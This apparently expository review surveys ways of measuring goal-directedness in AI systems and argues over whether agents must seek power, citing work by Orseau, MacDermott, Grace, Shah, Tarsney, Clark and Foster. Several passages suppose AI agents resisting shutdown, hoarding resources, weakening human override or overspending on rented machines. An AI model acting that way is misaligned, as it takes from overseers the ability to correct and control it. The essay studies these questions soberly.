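Orseau and colleagues developed a test that a computer can actually run. They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, whereas an *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer begins by treating the two as equally likely. If *D* is the probability of the observed behaviour for a device and *A* is its probability for an agent, Bayes' rule gives

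probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

*D* is an average over many possible devices, and *A* is an average over many possible goals and levels of competence.

In the experiment, the researchers steered a triangle around a walled grid with four coloured balloons and compared two explanations of its moves. In the first, the triangle was a device that could respond only to its last move and to what was in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ different rules. In the second, the triangle was an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons. The researchers calculated a penalty for each explanation, which is minus the natural logarithm of *D* or *A*. A lower penalty means a better explanation.

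| What the triangle did | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

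When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the penalties differed by 6.85, so the moves were about 940 times (e^6.85) as likely for an agent as for a device. This makes the probability of an agent 99.9%. For the random moves, the probability was 8%.

The results depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The penalty was 92.1 for agents that never changed their goal, compared with 64.5 for devices. Including agents that occasionally changed their goal reduced the penalty to 30.3 and made "agent" the better explanation. The wall-follower might also have scored better as an agent if the possible goals had included avoiding walls.

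The set of possible devices matters even more. If any program counts as a device, so does a planner with a destination. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, which in the maze example is the length of the planner. The telos margin must have a similar limit. If a 2,000-bit program can find the best action for any goal, no system it can imitate has a margin much above 2,000 bits, however complicated its behaviour looks. Even the paperclip maximiser's margin would be modest if a short planner could produce its behaviour, perhaps very slowly.

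Penalising slow programs would help, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty counts a device's computing time but not an agent's planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for describing the goal. There doesn't seem to be a deeper reason for doubling it rather than tripling it. Whether a goal is the simpler description therefore depends partly on how the measure treats the computation used for planning.

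### How much does a goal help with prediction?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

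The goal doesn't tell the observer how competent the mouse is, so the observer considers every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that does equally well, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single choice, the probability of each action in these policies is proportional to

e^(*β* × expected utility of the action).

When *β* is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and when *β* is very large, it almost always chooses the cheese. The policy that best predicts this mouse has *β* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives the cheese a probability of 80%. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same average for random guessing:

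MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2 (about 0.69), which equals one bit, and a mouse that tossed a coin would score 0. The score is in effect how much less information someone would need to record the mouse's choices if they knew its goal, so it is closely related to the maze example. But MEG doesn't count the information needed to describe the goal or the planner.

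The score stays the same if the observer doubles every utility, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from where the cheese is. An observer can also find evidence of long-term goals in the short term. If an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week.

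MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. They varied the number of squares that counted as the goal and calculated scores for optimal agents. One score used the goal they had set. For the other, an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

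| Squares in the goal | Score for the goal the researchers set | Score for the best goal the algorithm found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the researchers' goal generally fell as the goal became larger, because more policies reach a large goal and success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. The score for the algorithm's best goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better. When the researchers' goal was a single square, the algorithm's best goal scored lower, which shows that the search can miss the best answer. The score is very sensitive to an agent's mistakes. In a separate test, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the researchers' goal.

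MEG depends heavily on what the goals are about. If they can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is the same result as the theorem about deterministic systems. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as the agent's position. They note that measuring how directed a language model is towards its own output would tell us little. The same must be true of a sorting program or a calculator, because its output is nearly the whole outcome. We could instead measure how directed a calculator is towards the customer paying the right bill, but the score would then also depend on the customer.

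### Early tests on AI models

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy could arise. One is to choose a reward function at random and find a policy that is best for it. The other is to choose every move at random. The score is

probability of the policy from a random reward / probability of the policy from random moves.

Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms, and in each room it can stay or switch to the other. It has four possible policies, so choosing moves at random gives each policy a probability of 1/4. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Two policies do this, one for each room, and each is best with probability 1/2, so each scores (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. Always staying and always switching are best only when the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability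 0, so they score 0.

Larger problems have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to guess how a policy arose. In small random environments, the best clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state. They later used this approach in a taxi simulation, altering 70 to 80 moves in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals, probably because it had learned to detect how often the taxi stayed in the same place.

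They also tested LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) in solutions to maths problems, and other copies on only one or ten random tokens per solution. The rarer feedback was meant to resemble a goal that rewards only a few states. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds with over 70% accuracy, and it also worked on models trained on different maths problems. This shows that the training method affects the models' internal activity, but not that the copies with rarer feedback had more of a goal.

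Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something else, which is how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

Suppose random towers average 15 cm and a model could build an 18 cm tower by using its full ability. If it builds a 17 cm tower, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

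In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are now well behind the best models. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but there was no limit on the number of measurements. The researchers ran each task 30 times per model. They separately tested how well each model could estimate the height of one block, then used simulations to work out how tall its towers would be if it were equally careful in the full task.

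No model clearly reached its full ability in this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built towers without remeasuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of its full ability. The eight models ranked in roughly the same order in all four main tasks, so the score probably reflects something about the models and not just the tasks.

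Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, and taking few measurements would serve those goals. The score also doesn't test whether a goal describes the system better than a mechanism does. A working calculator would score 1 because it always adds as well as it can, but its telos margin is almost zero, so two measures of "goal-directedness" can give opposite results for the same device.

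*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with an analysis of a model's internal representations. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, to reach a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

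We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the model also had a goal of collecting keys or was just confused about the task. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained other networks to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves mostly fitted this map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense given the model's position on the map. Measures based only on behaviour leave out this useful evidence.

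### Does it matter that the answer depends on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. They define a frame as a set of decisions about what belongs to the system, what causes its actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. For example, the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that we can treat a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to the same situation.

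Abel and colleagues' main example of a choice about goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees, just as we could say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues ask what makes such goals meaningless. They conclude that we need a further principle to rule them out, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

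Abel and colleagues are right that a principle is needed, but "arbitrary" is too strong. "Always set 20 degrees" describes the broken thermostat's mechanism, and restating it as a goal makes the description no shorter and adds no predictions. For the robot in the large maze, a description of the goal is much shorter than the table. Anyone who wants short descriptions therefore has a reason to treat the two differently. They also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, but leave the details to future research.

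*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* goes further and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections uses a mouse in a maze with no cheese. The mouse may be searching hard, but no move is better than any other, so MEG gives it the same score as a mouse that is wandering about. This is a real limitation, similar to the problem of the cat waiting at an empty mousehole. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whatever it does. A score of zero seems right here, because an inevitable outcome is not evidence of a goal.

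A harder problem is how precisely to state the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it has only encountered cheddar, "find cheddar" predicts its behaviour as well as "find cheese" does. Preferring the shorter description helps only if we have already decided which concepts get short words, as with Wolfram's digits of π. Offering the mouse brie would help distinguish these two goals, but there will always be others that the experiment doesn't distinguish.

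Measurement is even harder when there are other agents. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is likely to do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't reason about it, and the calculations for several agents quickly become unmanageable.

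The same paper reports an attempt to detect goals inside neural networks. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment is fairly weak evidence for this because the classifier used only the raw weights, while Arghal and colleagues found useful information in a model's activity as it worked.

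Measures of goal-directedness can be useful even if they all depend on a frame. A car's speed may be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to the driver's seat, and it is still useful to measure. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for goal-directedness. Two researchers who consider different sets of goals and devices may disagree about a system without either being wrong. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that such measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

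The frame causes the most trouble when someone chooses it after seeing the behaviour, as in the example of the broken thermostat. If researchers choose the possible goals and mechanisms in advance, their choice doesn't settle which one will predict the behaviour, so the result can surprise them. They can also check the result by changing the surroundings. Suppose someone opens a new shortcut in the maze and marks it on the robot's map. The destination and the old table now predict different moves, and the robot's next move can match only one of them.

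## What follows from calling a computing system an agent?

If we call a system an agent just because it gives the outputs people want, then sorting programs and calculators are agents. We can expect a correct sorting program to produce an ordered list, and say it has failed its users if the list comes out in the wrong order. But we can't conclude that the program will find another way to order the list when its usual method fails, or that it will try to keep running when someone wants to switch it off. People with a goal often behave in both ways, so the word "agent" can easily suggest that the program will too.

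### What is the word good for?

Calling a system an agent can help us predict what it will do without knowing how it works. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what it was trying to do. If it was trying to find the cheapest ticket, they can guess that it will pick an inconvenient flight next time too, without examining its neural network. Calling a sorting program an agent doesn't improve our predictions, because we can already predict its output from its specification. Someone who knows that a program sorts by surname can predict that Patel will come after Jones, whether the program merges halves or swaps neighbours.

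Another gain is a single vocabulary for very different systems. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe thermostats, machines and people by how they choose actions, what they model and how they adapt:

| System | How it chooses actions | What it models | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the current temperature | Nothing | It doesn't |
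| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its own state and its surroundings | How steering and braking change its position and speed | Adjusts to driving conditions |
| Language model | Uses the conversation so far | Correlations between prompts and responses | Adjusts to the conversation |
| Human | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | What would have happened if they had acted differently | Thinks about its methods and changes them |

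The table makes the systems easier to compare, and people can dispute particular entries. The entry for language models now looks too low. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours, which would be hard without some idea of what their actions do. But a shared vocabulary may lead people to assume that what they know about one system holds for the others.

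### Three kinds of goal for a calculator

Many worries about AI agents start from the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. A calculator is a good test of this idea because its goal seems about as harmless as possible.

Suppose a calculator's goal is to give the right answer to each key press. When someone enters 2 + 2 =, it can do no better than display 4, and more memory or money wouldn't make that answer more correct. The goal also gives the calculator no reason to stop its owner from switching it off afterwards, because the answer is already right and the goal doesn't count answers it might have given later. It has no reason to want to be switched off either, since only the current answer counts.

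Now suppose its goal is for its display to show right answers for the next century. Anything that threatens the calculator now threatens the goal. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone throws it away, its chance of lasting the century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Halving the yearly risk would raise this to 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%, so the goal gives the calculator a reason to find a safe hiding place as well as a supply of batteries. A real pocket calculator can't get either, since it can only light up parts of its display, so it would behave the same way whichever goal it had. The difference between the goals would matter a lot for a program that could also send messages, spend money or copy itself to other computers.

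People might describe both goals as "giving right answers", but they are goals about different things:

- A goal about outputs specifies which responses are acceptable for each input.
- A goal about outcomes specifies which states of the world count as success, such as a display that is still working in a hundred years.
- A goal about whole histories gives a score to everything that happens from beginning to end, including what the system itself does.

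An agent can prefer one history to another even when both lead to the same outcome. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. They end up where they started with less money, but their history now includes the visit to Paris they wanted. The trip would be a mistake if they cared only about where they ended up.

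A goal about outputs can turn into one of the other kinds if the scores add up over time. Suppose the calculator gets a point for each right answer and its goal is to get as many points as possible. It then has a reason to stay on, and even to get people to ask it more questions. If its goal is instead never to give a wrong answer, and it occasionally makes mistakes, it would do best to avoid questions altogether, and being switched off would serve that goal.

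Levine also describes an idea from theoretical neuroscience, that a goal can be a probability distribution *g* over what the system would like to observe. The utility of an observation *x* is log *g*(*x*). If *g* gives a reading of 20 degrees a probability of 0.9 and a reading of 16 degrees a probability of 0.01, their utilities are about −0.1 and −4.6, using natural logarithms. Levine's example is a creature that expects a body temperature of 37 degrees, finds the cold surprising and puts on a coat. But a goal about observations is not quite the same as a goal about the world. If a thermostat's goal were only a reading of 20 degrees, a candle under its sensor could achieve that while the room stayed cold.

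### Does rational choice require a dangerous goal?

Some people have tried to show that any sufficiently intelligent system will have goals of the worrying kind. They start from "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that rational agents maximise expected utility. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. If they start with tea, they will pay for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and end up three pence poorer with the drink they started with.

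The best-known theorem here is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which Levine sets out. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't suddenly reverse them.
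- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them it prefers.

If so, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent finds lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M* exactly when

sum of *L*(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ sum of *M*(*o*) × *u*(*o*),

where each sum covers every outcome *o*. The worrying argument then continues roughly as follows. A superintelligent system would be rational, so it would maximise expected utility, so it would seek resources and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

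The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the last step doesn't follow. For any policy, we can define a utility function over whole histories:

*U*(history) = 1 if every action is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy always gets the highest possible score, so even a robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function of this kind. If someone comes to remove its battery, it goes on twitching until the power runs out, and its score is still 1. This depends on *U* scoring the history as a whole. If *U* gave a point for every correct twitch, the robot would have a reason to protect its battery, as the calculator did when it got points for right answers.

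This construction resembles the goals that fit every deterministic system, but Shah uses it to argue that a description fitting all behaviour cannot imply that a system is dangerous, because plenty of behaviour is harmless.

Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it could still make some behaviour more likely. Grace also replies that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. Suppose an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The program's goal might have been exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its goal is for you to have money and a good membership, and it weighs these differently each time, it is wasting your money by its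 own standards. The program, or whoever made it, then has a reason to make its preferences more consistent.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. If a system values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It would also waste less effort working against itself if its values were consistent. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

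In the comments on Grace's essay, Grace and Shah turned out to disagree less than they had seemed to. Grace distinguished *weakly* having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from *strongly* having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could push a system from weakly to strongly having goals, but objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. On balance, Shah thought that a superintelligent AI would care about things, but said that this was an assumption that coherence arguments couldn't prove.

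A sorting program doesn't seem to have goals, even in a weak sense, so pressure to be consistent can't affect the program, but it can affect the programmer. Suppose a faulty rule puts A before B, B before C and C before A. A program that works from left to right, swapping neighbours until none are out of order, will leave the list A, B, C alone but turn A, C, B into C, A, B. Users want the same three items to come out in one order, so the programmer has a reason to fix the rule.

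Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Grace's reply on the grounds that nobody has a good account of what a system's internal preferences are. He compared utility to the "health points" in computer games, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but we still wouldn't know what a health point would be in a real body. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a points system could still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought it would be a mistake to design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Ngo's objection is fair, and it applies to anyone who wants to infer what a system "really" prefers from its behaviour.

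*There are no coherence theorems* claims that the theorems people cite for the argument don't support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved what follows if preferences meet the four conditions, but not that anyone who violates a condition will lose money.

A more practical way to fill the gap in the argument is to look at how developers build AI systems. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, has an explicit objective, its reward. If the reward depends on what eventually happens in the world, training may well produce systems that care about outcomes. But Levine adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training. This argument is about how people train AI systems, so it gives no reason to worry about a calculator.

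### Would an agent with unknown goals seek power?

A *convergent instrumental goal* is something that would help an agent achieve a wide range of other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether power is one. Tarsney assumes that the agent makes a series of choices, which may involve chance, and ends up with one of a finite number of outcomes, of which there are at least three. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility depends only on the final outcome, but doubts that every highly optimised agent must behave like this.

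The analysis also treats the agent's goals as unknown, so its utilities are random. Three conditions apply:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- No range of utilities has zero probability.
- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. Suppose one door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between A and B. If no agent is indifferent between A and B, half of all random agents prefer B and take the second door. The other half prefer A, which they can get through either door, so they choose a door at random. In total, 75% take the second door. More generally, a random agent is more likely to take an option that offers every lottery another option does, plus some extra ones. It is certain to take that option if the extra lotteries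 let it do better than the other option would, whatever its goals are. In that case, it would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful option.

The result gives some support to the idea that agents will try to survive. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one lottery is left. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. The same argument applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore it.

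But many choices involve giving up one kind of power for another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The table gives the best expected utility the agent can get from each option:

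| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Rule out |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Make more likely |

Agents that are easy to please want to avoid the one bad outcome, while agents that are hard to please want the one good outcome. The three conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and another in which nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney therefore proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents are more likely to choose. The prediction works better for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. It may be of little use for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful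 people have rivals and seeking power requires sacrifices.

None of this gives a calculator a reason to seek power if its goal is only to answer each key press. We know that goal, so we have no reason to treat it as random. It also concerns the calculator's own responses, not final outcomes. Tarsney leaves most questions about preferences over an agent's own actions for later work, but accepts that an agent with such preferences might refuse power that would help it. If we knew nothing about those preferences either, the agent would presumably be as likely to dislike power as to like it. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

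### Would a sorting program qualify?

Four recent definitions of an agent or goal-directed system differ greatly in strictness. The loosest, in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), counts a system as goal-directed if its behaviour comes close to maximising some objective. A sorting program and the twitching robot both easily qualify. Clark uses this definition to argue that people's power to overrule an AI agent lowers the agent's chances of achieving its goal, so the agent will gain from weakening that power if it can do so easily enough.

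Clark calls goal-directedness the only property the argument needs, but then adds several others. The agent must be highly capable, treat its goal as settled and see no value in letting people correct its mistakes. Its preferences must also meet the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Clark points out that one proposal for making AI agents accept shutdown is to give them incomplete preferences on purpose, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

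Clark's conclusion about human control also requires a goal that takes time to achieve. An agent that needs a year will do worse if someone switches it off after a month. A sorting program needs perhaps a fraction of a second. Switching it off halfway through a sort would leave the list unsorted, but switching it off afterwards wouldn't affect the result. The program also contains no information about the switch. So it meets Clark's definition of an agent, but the conclusion doesn't apply to it.

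Levine wants mathematical definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers could use to measure whether an AI system has goals and beliefs. Levine agrees with the traditional view that calculators and compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) have no goals of their own, and presumably a sorting program doesn't either. One of Levine's two starting points describes an agent by a model of the world, beliefs, a policy and a utility for each possible history. But a sorting program fits this description if we give it a single step, a list that it sees in full, and a utility of 1 for the right output. The equations alone therefore don't separate calculators from agents, and Levine presents them only as a start.

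Levine also describes a test that could help, in which a thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Like Ashby's regulator with its wires swapped, the thermostat then makes a cold room colder. The theorem about world models suggests that an agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to have a model of what its actions do.

Miehling and colleagues build this ability into their definition. A system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions:

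1. It generates actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions are related to outcomes.
3. It can adapt when that relation changes, so that it does at least as well as before.

The thermostat doesn't meet the conditions for being an agent because it can't adapt. An agent has to choose its means, but not its objective. A sorting program arguably meets the first condition, since it uses the list to produce an output that somebody wants. It fails the second because it has no representation of what happens to the list afterwards. To test the third condition, suppose that a new printer prints every list from the bottom up. A person who noticed this would send the list in reverse order. The sorting program would keep sending the same output, so the names would print from Z to A.

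*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives the strictest of the four definitions. It proposes that agency should become one of the basic ideas on which computer scientists build systems, like the file or the process. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's definition gives an agent four parts: a goal, a memory that lasts between interactions, a way to observe and act on its environment, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do as it goes along.

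A sorting program has no policy generator, because its programmer chose the procedure in advance, and it usually remembers nothing between runs. Foster also excludes a language model without memory, as well as a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a state people specified. If a computer drifts from that state, the operator corrects it, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Nagel would probably have called the operator goal-directed, but people wrote its policy before it started.

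Foster's contrast between programs and goals is compatible with agents doing nothing but computing. Foster accepts that the AI model inside an agent is itself a fixed function while it runs. The contrast is in how much of a system's behaviour people settle in advance. This is a matter of degree, ranging from fixed procedures through planners to systems that can deal with tools and situations their designers never described.

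The distinction matters in practice because agents of this kind need different controls. Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud computers and responds to a fault by renting more machines and paying for diagnostic services. An operating system can stop a process that uses too much memory, but it has no information about what the agent's goal is worth to the company, and the bill may arrive after the agent has overspent. Foster therefore argues that agents need budgets that weigh costs against goals. They also need limits on their authority, because an agent that can delete a database may have permission to do so only for some goals. A sorting program needs only a memory limit and permission to change one file.
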